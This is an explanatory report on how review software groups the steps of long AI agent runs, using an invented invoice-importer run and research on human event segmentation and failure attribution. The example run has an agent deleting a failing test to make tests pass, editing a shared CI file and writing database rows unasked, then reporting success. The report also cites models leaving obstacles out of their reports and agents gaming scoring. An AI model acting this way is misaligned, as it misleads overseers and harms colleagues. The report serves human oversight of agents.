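# Grouping the steps of long AI agent runs by subgoal, time or resource

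## What an agent run records and what a reviewer looks for

An AI agent can take hundreds of steps on one task, such as repairing a program, and a person often has to check the work afterwards. Reading every step in order is slow, so the software that displays the work usually folds the steps into groups with short titles, and the reader opens those that look relevant. The software can group steps by their purpose, by when they happened, or by the files and outside systems they touched. Each choice puts different steps together and hides different ones behind a title, which affects which problems the reader is likely to find, such as a mistake early in the work or a database change that nobody asked for.

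Psychologists who study how people divide activity into events, and ergonomists who break work down into goals, studied versions of this problem long before AI agents existed. Their results apply only partly to agent runs, and a reader needs to know what an agent's record contains to see which parts apply.

### Agents, steps and logs

People use the word "agent" loosely. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026), a paper about a debugging tool for agents that write software, defines an agent as a program that relies on a large language model to plan and carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal, and that acts on its environment through those actions. The paper distinguishes the language model from the tools (a code search, a file editor, a command that runs tests) and from the agent program, which is ordinary software that connects the model and the tools. The model produces text. A tool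 call happens when that text includes a request for a tool and the agent program runs the tool with the arguments given.

In each cycle, the agent program sends the model a prompt, the model responds by suggesting a tool call, and the program makes the call and passes the tool's output back to the model. In this report, a step is one action and its result. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third component, the "thought", which is the text where the model sets out its reasoning or plan before it acts. When this text is recorded, it belongs to the step it leads to. A run is everything the agent does on one task, from the instruction to the final report, and the log is the recorded sequence of steps. Research papers often call the run a "trajectory".

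Raw logs are hard to read because they present prompts, responses, calls and outputs as one long sequence. Hutter and Pradel cite a study in which the average run length ranged from 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), depending on the agent. A log can also be incomplete in a way that is easy to miss, because it records what each tool returned, which may not include everything the tool changed. For example, a command that prints "done" may have rewritten three files. AgentStepper uses a version control system to track code changes separately and shows them next to the conversation between the model and its tools.

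### How long runs have become

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert working time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally, because the task suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those are more often guesses than measurements. METR (2026) counted 228 tasks in the suite, of which 31 take a human eight hours or longer. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this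 suite.

METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a press report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about one work week. That figure has passed through two news outlets, so it is better read as a rough estimate than as a measurement.

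These numbers don't measure how long an agent runs. METR says that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Elapsed times are available for a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives 5 hours and 18 minutes for the fastest run and about 15 hours for the median. One hacking exercise can't represent agent work in general, but it shows that a person may arrive in the morning to the log of a run that lasted all night.

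Reviewers often have many such logs to read. For one evaluation, METR launches six runs per task, about a thousand in all. Its staff use language models, keyword search and their own reading to flag runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring. Several people then check the flagged runs.

### Tracing an error and listing side effects

A reviewer is a person who reads a finished run to judge whether the agent did the task correctly and what else it changed. The finished product alone isn't enough to judge either. Sajadi and colleagues point out that a reviewer can't tell from a passing patch which evidence the agent used, or from a failing one whether the agent found the bug, ignored feedback or drifted away from the task. The agent's closing report is a poor substitute for the log. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which reports that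 two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

One of the reviewer's jobs is to trace a wrong result back to where it began. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that traditional programs throw an error at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently and go on to a wrong output. The reviewer looks for the originating error, which is the earliest step that introduces a mistake that the agent never repairs and that affects the result. Both conditions are needed because agents make many mistakes that they later fix or that don't affect the result.

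Researchers who try to automate this job call it failure attribution, and they usually define the mistake they are looking for by what would have happened without it. *DCFA* (2026) defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. *HPFA* (2026) describes a procedure that takes a failed run with steps s₁ to sₙ, keeps everything before step k, replaces sₖ with a different step of the same size, and lets the agent continue to the end. The root cause is the step with the smallest k for which some replacement leads to a correct outcome. *HPFA* treats later steps as consequences, even if correcting them would also have saved the run.

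A reviewer can seldom carry out this procedure, because the run may have changed a live system and an agent that starts again from the middle may succeed by luck. Taken literally, the procedure also lets a sound early step qualify as the originating error, since the agent might have avoided the later mistake had it happened to open a different file first. The definition of an originating error therefore requires an actual mistake. *DeFA* (2026) comes close to this in practice. It compares plausible errors and checks whether a correct alternative to each was feasible at that point and would have turned failure into success. In its worked example, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings, another uses the table four steps later to compare two rankings, and a wrong count appears three steps after that. DeFA places the error at the comparison, because the retrieval supplied the data and the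 final output only passed the mistake on.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls manual tracing of this kind prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. Sajadi and colleagues cite an earlier project in which two researchers labelled by hand how thoughts, actions and results relate to one another in 120 program-repair runs. There were 14,000 pairs to label, and the initial annotation took months.

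The reviewer's other job is to list the side effects, meaning changes the agent made that it was not asked to make. There may be no symptom to work back from, because the result can be entirely correct and the agent may have made the change competently and for a sensible reason. The reviewer also cannot stop after finding one side effect, as they could with an originating error, because the list is complete only when they have accounted for every step that could have changed something. Some researchers list every error in a run, but that is a different exercise because a side effect need not be an error.

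Tracing goes better when the display keeps dependent steps together, such as the retrieval of a table and its misuse four steps later. When a reviewer is listing side effects, it helps if no step that changes something is hidden under a harmless-sounding title. A display may do one of these well and the other badly.

### What a grouping is

A grouping is a rule that assigns the steps of a run to groups. Its most important property is whether it puts each step in exactly one group. If it does, the groups form a partition, so their sizes add up to the number of steps in the run, and a reviewer who opens every group sees every step once.

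Other groupings repeat steps or leave some out, and either can be reasonable. A command that copies records from a file into a database touches both, so a rule that sorts steps by resource must either pick one or show the command twice. Showing it twice takes up space and makes the run look longer than it was. A view that lists only the steps that changed something is short and suits a search for side effects, but it is poorly suited to finding an error that began with a misread file, because it omits the read. If a display doesn't mark its omissions, the reviewer can't tell whether nothing happened or steps were left out. Adding up the group sizes won't always reveal missing steps, since one repeated step and one missing step cancel out.

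A group is contiguous when its steps follow one another in the log without a gap, and a boundary is the point between two steps where one such group ends and the next begins. A run of n steps has n − 1 possible boundaries, each of which can be used or not, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide the run into contiguous groups, or 524,288 for a run of 20 steps. If groups can also combine steps from different parts of the log, there are about 52 trillion ways to group those 20 steps. Almost all of these groupings would be useless to a reader, and only the few rules based on something a reviewer cares about are worth considering.

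A label is the short text that stands for a group while it is closed. Reviewers see only the label until they open the group, so even a sound grouping can hide a great deal if its labels are vague. A level is one layer of a display in which groups contain smaller groups or steps.

### An example run of twenty steps

The following run is invented, and it is shorter than many real ones so that it fits in a table. It contains one originating error and several unrequested changes. A company uses a program called the invoice importer to read invoices and store them in a database. The agent's instruction is "fix the date bug in the invoice importer and make the tests pass".

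| Step | Action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read the issue (the bug report) | Description of the date bug |
| 2 | Search the code | Date handling is in parser.py |
| 3 | Read parser.py | Contents of the file |
| 4 | Read the test file | Contents of the file |
| 5 | Run the tests | Some fail |
| 6 | Edit parser.py, wrongly assuming day-first dates | File saved |
| 7 | Run the tests | Some still fail |
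| 8 | Read the staging database | Existing invoice rows |
| 9 | Edit the shared ci.yml | File saved |
| 10 | Run the tests | Some still fail |
| 11 | Install a package | Package installed, lockfile changed |
| 12 | Edit parser.py | File saved |
| 13 | Run the tests | One fails |
| 14 | Delete the failing test from the test file | File saved |
| 15 | Run the tests | All pass |
| 16 | Run the importer | 40 rows written to the staging database |
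| 17 | Read those rows | The 40 rows |
| 18 | Edit the changelog | File saved |
| 19 | Commit the five changed files and push | Push accepted |
| 20 | Report success | Run ends |

The staging database is a copy of the real system that staff use to try things out. The file ci.yml holds the settings for automatic tests, and several of the company's projects share it. The lockfile records the exact version of every package the program uses. A commit saves a set of file changes as one unit, and a push sends it to the server where colleagues can get it. The five files in the commit are parser.py, ci.yml, the lockfile, the test file and the changelog. Step 11 takes eleven minutes and every other step takes less than one, so the whole run takes under half an hour.

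The original error is at step 6. The invoices put the month first, so 03/04/2026 means 4 March, but after the edit the importer stores it as 3 April and gives no warning. Step 12 changes the same file and leaves the assumption in place. The test that fails at step 13 checks a month-first date, and the agent deletes that test. A better action at step 12 or step 14 would still have corrected the result, and a closer look at the rows in step 17 might have too. A reviewer who reads backwards from the end will find the deletion first and may well stop there, because it looks much worse than a wrong guess about a date format, but restoring the test would not correct any of the dates. A real log would also not mark step 6 as wrong. The word "wrongly" is in the table only because the example is invented.

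Three side effects are worth following through the different groupings: the edit to ci.yml in step 9, the deleted test in step 14 and the 40 database rows in step 16. The edit to ci.yml can change how other teams' tests run. Deleting the test fits the literal wording of "make the tests pass", but nobody asked for fewer tests. Strictly, the changes to the lockfile and the changelog are side effects too, but most reviewers would probably note them and accept them as ordinary parts of a fix. Unlike the other changes, the rows are in the staging database and not in the commit. Someone who compares the files before and after the run will see the changed settings and the missing test, and can undo both by reverting the commit, but that would not remove the rows, some of which have the wrong dates.

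## How people divide what they watch into events

Someone who reads the importer run from the top will probably divide it on their own into stages in which the agent looks around, tries a repair, gets stuck, and eventually gets the tests to pass. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1970s, mostly with films of people doing ordinary things. They know a fair amount about where people put the boundaries and what they notice and remember around them.

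### The key-press method

The psychologist Darren Newtson introduced the standard method in 1973. Viewers watch a film and press a button whenever they judge that one meaningful action has ended and a different one has begun. *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance* (Newtson, 1977) reports a series of experiments with this method. The experimenters told viewers there was no right or wrong way to do the task, and in some experiments they asked viewers to mark the smallest or the largest units that seemed natural.

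To check whether such loose instructions produced consistent results, Newtson had 57 students mark eight short silent films and then mark the same films again five weeks later. He divided the films into two-second intervals and counted the presses in each. The counts from the two sessions correlated at about 0.6 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), whichever size of unit the students were looking for. They could hardly have remembered their presses for five weeks, so something in the films must have guided them. Students who pressed often during one film also tended to press often during the others, with average correlations between 0.69 and 0.79.

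To measure how well people agree, researchers turn each person's marks into a row of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the person put a boundary, and correlate that row with the average of everyone else's rows. *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (Panela, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) used this measure for printed stories. The consensus boundaries are the places that many people mark.

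People agree much better on where the main boundaries are than on how many there should be. *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (Michelmann, Norman and colleagues, 2023) used data from 205 people who listened to a 7.5-minute story. On the first hearing, the consensus had 19 boundaries, but individual listeners marked from 3 to 86. If reviewers of agent runs vary even half as much, no fixed number of groups will suit all of them.

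### Small units inside larger ones

The disagreement about numbers matters less if people who mark more boundaries mark the same main ones as everyone else and add others in between. In *Perceiving, remembering, and communicating structure in events* (2001), Zacks, Tversky and Iyer tested whether each viewer's own fine units nest inside their coarse ones in a similar way. Participants watched videos of everyday events twice, marking coarse units once and fine units once, and some also described what was happening. If the units nest, a viewer's coarse boundaries should fall at moments that the same viewer also marked as fine boundaries. Both the marks and the descriptions fitted a hierarchy, which was stronger when viewers described the activity while they watched.

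Kurby and Zacks (2008) reviewed the research in *Segmentation in the perception and memory of events* and concluded that people segment at several timescales at once. The levels also seem to follow goals, since people describing coarse units tend to mention higher-level goals than people describing fine units do. In the importer run, a reader might see steps 6 to 15 as "getting the tests to pass" and, within them, steps 12 and 13 as one attempt at a repair. These findings give decent support to displays in which large groups open into smaller ones, at least where both sizes follow the order of the log.

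### Event segmentation theory

Event segmentation theory, which Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues set out in 2007, is the best-known explanation of why people perceive a boundary at a particular moment. According to the theory, viewers hold a model of the current event in working memory, built from what they have just seen and what they know about events of that kind. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* gives the example of watching someone serve coffee to a guest. The model lets the viewer predict that the guest will pick up the cup and roughly how the guest will move.

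Viewers constantly compare such predictions with what happens. The prediction error stays low while an event runs its normal course and jumps when something changes. *Dynamic prediction during perception of everyday events* gives the example of a hot dog over a fire. For several minutes it only gets warmer, which anyone can predict, but once it starts to brown, nobody can say exactly when it will burn. When the error gets large enough, the viewer experiences a boundary and drops or updates the old model, which *Organisation of event files* describes as a reset. According to the theory, attention to the outside world rises briefly while the viewer puts together a new model, and then the error falls again.

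*Dynamic data visualizations as events*, a study of people watching animated maps, cites computational work in which short spikes in prediction error predicted event boundaries better than long stretches of high uncertainty did. A viewer who is confused throughout may therefore have trouble finding clear boundaries.

In the importer run, a reader expects the agent to edit parser.py after the tests fail at step 5, and at step 6 it does. That step contains the originating error, but it wouldn't surprise a reader who doesn't know the invoices' date format. After the second failed test run, the reader expects another edit to the parser, but the agent opens the staging database and changes ci.yml. According to the theory, prediction error should jump there, and the reader's extra attention would fall close to one of the side effects. If the theory applies to logs, surprise should help readers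 notice out-of-place changes but do little to help them notice mistakes that look like ordinary progress.

Researchers still disagree about whether prediction error alone explains where people perceive event boundaries. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* treats it as one candidate among the signals that might trigger an update to the mind's model. Another possibility is that people respond to a change in the situation, whether or not they expected it. For example, most people would probably put a boundary where a diner pays the bill and leaves the restaurant, even though this is unsurprising.

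### Which changes make a boundary

Rolf Zwaan and colleagues proposed the event-indexing model in 1995 for readers of stories. In this model, readers keep track of time, place, the characters, what causes what, and the characters' goals. A change in any of these makes an event boundary more likely. *How the brain segments experience*, a study of memory for narratives, lists the same five. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* notes that people often mark a boundary in a text or film when a character moves to another location.

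Agent runs have rough counterparts to all five. Matching the five to the three ways of grouping steps is an interpretation, and some fit more closely than others.

| Dimension | Change in a story | Possible counterpart in a run | Related grouping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | The next chapter starts a week later | A long wait between two steps | Time |
| Place | A character enters another building | The agent turns to another file or system | Resource |
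| Actor | Another character takes over | A second agent or a person steps in | None of the three |
| Cause | Something happens that earlier events did not lead to | A step that does not follow from earlier results | None directly |
| Goal | A character starts to pursue something else | The agent turns to another subgoal | Subgoal |

Goal and time carry over fairly well to agent runs. Place is harder to apply, because an agent moves between files far more often than a character moves between buildings. In the importer run, the agent turns to something different at almost every step (steps 16 and 17, which both involve the staging database, are a rare exception). A boundary at every move would leave nearly every step in its own group. In fiction, a change of place is a useful cue, and language models rely on it. *Story Ribbons* (2025) used a language model to divide 36 stories into scenes and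 classified 3,796 of the divisions using the model's own explanations. Changes of location accounted for 72.7% of them. A model that treats files as locations would probably divide a log far too finely.

The row for cause has no grouping of its own, although a reviewer follows causes when tracing an error. In the importer run, unrelated steps such as the edit to ci.yml separate the wrong assumption at step 6 from the failing test at step 13. Grouping by resource would at least put steps 6 and 12 together, because both edit parser.py.

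The key-press method is also limited because each press marks a moment, so it can only divide a film into contiguous groups. The experiments support contiguous phases, and goals as a reason to start a new one. They can't show whether people would find it natural to group steps 3, 6 and 12 under "parser.py" when other steps lie between them, so evidence for that kind of grouping has to come from other sources.

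### What viewers notice and remember at boundaries

Newtson and Engquist reported in 1976 that people attend better and remember more at boundaries. Newtson's 1977 report describes one such experiment. Twenty people first marked the boundaries in nine 30-second films. From each film, the researchers picked three moments that many people had marked and three that few had. They cut four, eight or twelve frames (a sixth, a third or half of a second) at those moments and spliced the film back together. Another 21 people watched the cut films and pressed a button whenever they noticed something missing.

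With four frames removed, viewers noticed on average 3.95 of the nine cuts at boundaries and 3.24 of the nine between boundaries. With eight frames removed, they noticed 5.48 and 2.91, and with twelve the gap was wider still. Longer cuts were easier to notice only if they fell at a boundary. False alarms were rare, at about one per viewer. Cuts at boundaries might be easier to see simply because people move more there. Newtson replied that the actors moved almost constantly, but he conceded that subtler physical differences might remain.

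In the next experiment, 79 students saw three stills from each of eight films, taken either from boundaries or from the stretches between them. They rated how understandable the stills were on a scale from 1 to 9. When the stills were in the right order, those from boundaries averaged 7.32 and the others 4.95. People who had watched the full films rated the films 7.25, so three stills from boundaries were about as understandable as the whole film.

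That is encouraging for anyone who wants to summarise a group by its first and last steps, but an understandable summary can still be incomplete. If steps 12 to 15 form a group, the first step is an edit to parser.py and the last is a test run in which everything passes. A summary made of those two steps would clearly describe a repair but omit the deleted test.

The effect on memory for stills was smaller. After watching the first halves of the films, viewers recognised 70% of the stills they had seen from boundaries and 61% of the others they had seen. After the second halves, the figures were 76% and 73%.

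Event boundaries also seem to make earlier material harder to retrieve. Swallow, Zacks and Abrams (2009), in *Event Boundaries in Perception Affect Memory Encoding and Updating*, paused film clips five seconds after an object had appeared and tested whether viewers recognised it. Strickland and Keil (2011), in *Event completion*, summarise the finding as better memory for things from the current event than from the previous one, even when the delay was the same. In related work, Smith, Kurby and Bailey (2023) found in *Events shape long-term memory for story information* that readers linked pieces of information more strongly in memory when they belonged to the same event.

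A reviewer who reaches the failing test at step 13 has probably crossed several event boundaries since the early edit at step 6. The edit is still in the log, but the reviewer has to think of going back to it. A display that puts a cause and its effect in different groups could make the reviewer slightly less likely to do so, although these studies didn't test boundaries imposed by a display.

The size of the units also affects what people remember. In *Memorial consequences of variation in behavior perception*, viewers who divided a film finely remembered more details of the actions, while viewers who divided it coarsely remembered more details unrelated to the actions. Side effects are actions, so this is a modest reason to give small groups to a reviewer who is looking for them. People can also divide activity about as usual but remember less of it. When Newtson had viewers count backwards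 aloud during the films, they marked almost as many units as viewers without a second task, but scored 56% rather than 65% on a later memory test.

### Remembering a moment that the film left out

Strickland and Keil tested whether people fill gaps in an event. They made short films of someone doing things such as kicking a ball, throwing a card or putting a golf ball. They cut the moment of contact or release from some versions, removing about 11 frames (a little over a third of a second). One group of viewers then saw the ball or card in flight. A second group saw something irrelevant from the same scene, such as a person walking. A third saw the first group's footage with its segments out of order.

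After each film, viewers looked at a series of stills and said whether each one had appeared. Those who had seen the flight wrongly said yes to the missing moment 74% of the time, compared with 51% for viewers of the irrelevant ending and 47% for viewers of the scrambled film. The experiment had 58 participants, and a second one of the same size with new films gave 55%, 28% and 27%. The three groups were about equally accurate on other pictures, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the difference. Viewers made the mistake within seconds of the end of the film.

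In the first experiment, about half of the answers were wrong even without the flight, so the flight added roughly 25 percentage points. Strickland and Keil suggest that people compress an event when they store it and add whatever the causal story requires. Their data do not show whether viewers mistake a prediction for something they saw or work out the missing moment afterwards. *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations*, a follow-up with three experiments, found that people filled in the missing moment equally often in familiar and unfamiliar contexts, so familiarity doesn't seem to be necessary.

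A closed group with a plausible label might have a similar effect, though this is an inference, since the participants saw films without labels. Suppose a display folds steps 12 to 15 into a group called "Fix remaining test failure", and the next group begins with a successful run of the importer. Like the ball in flight, the successful run implies that something normal happened just before. A reviewer who never opened the group could later be fairly sure they had read that the agent repaired the code, when it had actually deleted a test.

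The effect may be weaker in practice, because the film viewers didn't know where the cuts were, whereas reviewers can see that a group is closed, and careful ones know it contains steps they haven't read. But a run can have dozens of closed groups, and reviewers have to remember which ones they opened. An easy precaution is to write labels that name the actions, such as "Edited parser, deleted one test", which leave much less to fill in than labels that name only the result.

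### From films to logs

Most participants in this research watched familiar activities on film, once and at a fixed speed. Someone reviewing an agent run reads text about work that may be unfamiliar, and can set the pace and reread. Each of these differences could change the results.

Moving from film to text looks like the smallest problem. A 1963 study by Dickman, which Newtson describes, resembles the reviewer's situation. Viewers watched a film and then sorted numbered cards, each describing one small action, into groups that felt like single happenings. They agreed better than chance on the overall pattern of divisions, and much of their disagreement came from choosing larger or smaller units within a hierarchy of goals and subgoals. Panela and colleagues gave 20 people printed stories of about 1,500 words, without paragraph breaks, and asked them to draw a line between two words wherever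 a large event ended. People did this without trouble, but the stories came from a memoir and were written to be absorbing, unlike most logs.

Unfamiliar work is a bigger concern. In one of Newtson's experiments from 1973, viewers who saw an actor do something unexpected divided the rest of the film more finely, apparently to understand it better. But *Dynamic data visualizations as events* suggests that people watching a map with no obvious trend, or with a description that doesn't match the trend, may never form a stable model of what is going on, so no spike in prediction error stands out. A misleading label on a group of steps is also a description that doesn't match what follows, so it could cause the same problem. A reviewer who knows little about invoice software might need finer groups and more accurate labels than the agent's developer would.

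Rereading a run probably helps. The 205 listeners in the data that Michelmann and colleagues used heard their story twice, and they agreed more and responded faster the second time, when they knew what was coming. A reviewer who has already read the final report is in a similar position. It is unknown whether rereading also corrects the false memories that Strickland and Keil found.

Software may also use a language model to place the boundaries (the section on subgoals covers how well this works on agent logs). Michelmann and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to copy out three stories and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. Its boundaries matched the human consensus better than chance and were closer to it than the average listener's on a first hearing. But GPT-3 divided the stories too finely. It split a 25-minute science-fiction story into 139 events,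 while the listeners' consensus had 30 boundaries, and asking for "long" events only reduced the number to 76.

The comparison with individual listeners also makes GPT-3 look somewhat better than it should. Michelmann and colleagues counted the share of sentence breaks at which two divisions differ, which penalises anyone who marks many boundaries. For the science-fiction story, an answer with no boundaries would have differed from the consensus at only 30 breaks, while GPT-3's differed at more than a hundred.

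Panela and colleagues used correlations, which give no credit to an answer that marks no boundaries. They ran each of two newer models 20 times per story to match their 20 readers. GPT-4, on its less random settings, marked about as many boundaries as people did, and a group of its runs matched a group of readers better than two groups of readers matched each other. Meta's LLaMA 3.0 marked too many boundaries, and its runs matched readers less well than readers matched each other. Agreement with people therefore depends on the model, and a model that agrees with people on a memoir may not agree with them on a software log.

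Panela and colleagues then showed 11 new readers the same stories with red lines marking GPT-4's boundaries and other red lines placed deliberately in the middle of events. The readers rated each line from −1 (surely not a boundary) to 1 (surely a boundary). They were confident about GPT-4's boundaries, but their ratings for the misplaced lines averaged almost exactly zero, so overall they neither accepted nor rejected them. With only 11 people this is weak evidence, but it suggests that reviewers might not object when software divides a run badly.

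## Grouping steps by time

Software can divide a log into contiguous groups without judging what the steps were for. It needs only the order of the steps and, for some rules, a clock or a list of events to watch for. Such rules need very little compute, give the same groups every time and put each step in exactly one group. However, a boundary can fall in the middle of a piece of work.

### Fixed numbers of steps

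The simplest rule closes a group after a set number of steps. The table shows the importer run grouped by this rule with two window sizes, and by a rule that starts a new group after any step longer than five minutes.

| Rule | Groups of steps |
| --- | --- |
| Windows of five | 1–5, 6–10, 11–15, 16–20 |
| Windows of four | 1–4, 5–8, 9–12, 13–16, 17–20 |
| Pause of more than five minutes | 1–11, 12–20 |

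The windows of five look sensible only by luck. The first ends just before the agent starts editing, and the third ends when the tests pass. If the agent had opened one more file at the start, every boundary would fall one step earlier in the work, so the deleted test (step 14) would end one group and the passing test run (step 15) would start the next. Windows of four separate the parser edit at step 12 from the test run that checks it, and the 40 new database rows from the step where the agent reads them back.

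*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) objects to fixed windows because their scope is preset and doesn't depend on what the agent did, but they performed fairly well in *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026). In that study, agents stated each hypothesis before pursuing it, and the researchers cut the runs at those statements. A language model then tried to match each block of actions to its own hypothesis, choosing among all the hypotheses from the same run. It was right 49.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% for windows of equal length and 20.8% for guessing, so the windows achieved more than three quarters of the improvement over chance. A likely reason is that neighbouring steps usually belong to the same piece of work, wherever the boundaries fall. The windows probably also benefited from information that a display wouldn't have, since the chance level was the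 same in both conditions, which suggests that each run was cut into as many windows as it had hypotheses.

### Limits on text length

Groups with equal numbers of steps can contain very different amounts of text, because one tool call may return a single line and another a whole file. This matters most when a language model reads the log, since it can process only a limited amount of text at once. Cutting the raw text at a fixed length instead risks separating a tool call from its result.

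*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), which selects good stretches of runs as training data, avoids most such cuts by marking safe points in the log. A point is safe after a result has arrived, for example, but not while a tool is still running. If the last boundary was at entry tₖ₋₁, the next is at

tₖ = min(Sₖ ∪ {tₖ₋₁ + L_max}),

where Sₖ is the set of safe points at least L_min entries after the last boundary. In other words, the window closes at the first safe point after it reaches its minimum size, and if none comes before the maximum, it closes there anyway. A model evaluates each window and passes a short summary to the next. The summary helps only if it mentions the right thing. For the importer run, "parser edited, some tests still fail" would be an accurate summary of the early steps, but it leaves out the day-first assumption.

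### Pauses

A pause rule starts a new group when the time between two actions exceeds a threshold. Web search researchers have often used 30 minutes, apparently following work from 1994. In *Beyond the Session Timeout* (2008), Jones and Klinkner tested how well such thresholds identify when people switch tasks.

The study used three days of searches by each of 312 Yahoo users, 8,226 queries in all. Annotators assigned every query to a goal, meaning a single information need, and to a mission, meaning a set of related goals. One user's mission was to find hiking spots around San Francisco, and it included a separate goal for each park. The table shows how often each rule correctly predicted whether a boundary lay between two successive queries.

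| Rule | Goal boundaries | Mission boundaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never place a boundary | 54.2% | 70.9% |
| Pause over 5 minutes | 71.2% | 75.6% |
| Pause over 30 minutes | 66.5% | 78.6% |
| Pause over 60 minutes | 64.2% | 77.6% |
| Pause over 120 minutes | 62.0% | 76.1% |

Pauses help somewhat in detecting a change of goal, but no threshold works well, because people can switch goals quickly or pause partway through one. The hiker moved from one park to another within three seconds, but took almost eight minutes between two queries about the same reserve. A 30-minute rule would have split 15% of all goals. Users also interleaved 16% of goals with others or came back to them later, and any contiguous group that covers such a goal also includes unrelated queries.

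The wording of the queries indicated goal boundaries much better than the time between them. About a quarter of the queries repeated the one before, which makes part of the task easy, so Jones and Klinkner also ran their tests without the repeats. In those tests, a classifier that measured only how much the spelling changed from one query to the next classified 85.0% of goal boundaries correctly. Adding the time between queries left that figure unchanged.

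*Identification of User Sessions with Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering* reports a much better result for time. Its method compares each gap with the user's own rhythm of activity, and it matched human judgments on 98% of session boundaries. The two findings are compatible because a session is a period of activity, which can include several tasks.

Pauses are probably even less useful in agent logs. A person who stops searching may have finished, but an agent that pauses is usually waiting for a slow tool. In the importer run, any threshold between one and eleven minutes produces a single boundary, after the package installation at step 11. This boundary falls in the middle of the parser fix and separates the originating error from the deleted test. A rule that compared each wait with the usual time for that tool might ignore the installation. A wait for a person's approval is more meaningful,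 but the log would normally record the approval, and software could use that entry directly.

Measuring a gap in steps rather than clock time removes the effect of slow tools. *When Does Overlap Help?* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, collects the steps that mention the same name or account number and splits the collection wherever more than 60 steps pass without a mention. This rule would never apply to a short run.

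### Marked events

Log entries such as commits, test verdicts and messages that hand work from one agent to another are natural places for a boundary. How well these boundaries work depends on the agent's habits. The importer run has only one commit, at step 19, so a rule that cuts after commits would leave nearly everything in one group.

Test runs are more frequent, and cutting after each one gives the groups 1–5, 6–7, 8–10, 11–13, 14–15 and 16–20. Step 14, which deletes a test, is grouped with only the successful test run in step 15, so the deletion is easy to see. Cutting only where the pass/fail result changes instead gives a single boundary, before step 15, which separates the deletion from the successful run.

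### The segmentation in LongRCA Bench

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) groups steps using both text limits and marked events. The benchmark consists of 1,140 failed runs in which people marked the step that is essentially the originating error. The paper also proposes Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA), a method for finding that step automatically. RCTA divides the log into segments so that a language model can summarise them one at a time.

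The program goes through the log in order, adding steps to the current segment. It starts a new segment:

- before a step that would take the text past 32,000 characters, although a single very long step may exceed the limit;
- when the segment already contains 80 steps;
- after a finish step, or before a completion step or a handoff to a different role, provided the segment has at least eight steps and 10,000 characters;
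- before a step that changes the latest explicit verdict (pass or fail), provided the segment has at least 10,000 characters;
- in some cases at an ordinary change of role, once the segment has reached 24,000 characters.

Each segment after the first comes with up to five steps from the end of the previous one as context. In one call per segment, the model summarises the segment's purpose and lists steps that may be related to the failure. In another call, it uses all the summaries to merge neighbouring segments that serve the same subgoal into phases. If the program can't parse the answer, each segment becomes its own phase. The program then retrieves the original text of up to 80 listed steps, adds earlier handoff instructions, and prompts the model to name the step where the error began and the agent responsible. A run with m segments needs m + 2 calls, not counting retries.

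Subgoals are used only after the program has cut the log into segments, so a phase can't begin in the middle of a segment. The segments are also fairly large. Steps in the benchmark average roughly 1,170 characters (about 208 million characters in 178,137 steps), so the text limit would close a segment after about 27 average steps. A segment would reach the 80-step limit first only in logs with very short steps.

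With steps of that average length, the rules would cut the importer run once, before step 15, where the verdict changes from fail to pass. This puts the deleted test and the success in different segments. The overlap largely fixes this, because the second segment comes with steps 10 to 14 as context. A display for people could similarly show the last few steps of the previous group in grey.

Changes of role are an imperfect cue because the sender named in the log isn't always the agent that acted. In one software-repair run, the log lists the terminal as the sender of the entry with the originating error, but that entry relays another agent's report that it had finished its work. The annotators attributed the error to that agent.

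### How far back the error lies

The runs in LongRCA Bench have a median length of 145 steps, and the longest has 728. The median number of steps after the originating error is 48, and 28.4% of runs have more than 100 steps after it. On average, the error comes a quarter of the way through the software-repair runs and about three fifths of the way through the travel-planning runs, which make up 60% of the benchmark.

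Other collections have much shorter runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports averages of 28, 33 and 10 steps for its three sources. Part of the difference may come from how projects count steps. In one LongRCA run, five tool calls from a single model output appear as steps 73 to 77. This is another problem with fixed windows, since a window of five steps could contain five rounds of work or just one.

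A reviewer who worked backwards through windows of five steps would reach the median error in the tenth window, or in the second if the segments were 27 steps long. The distance doesn't show how long the error had visible effects, because many of the later steps may have nothing to do with it.

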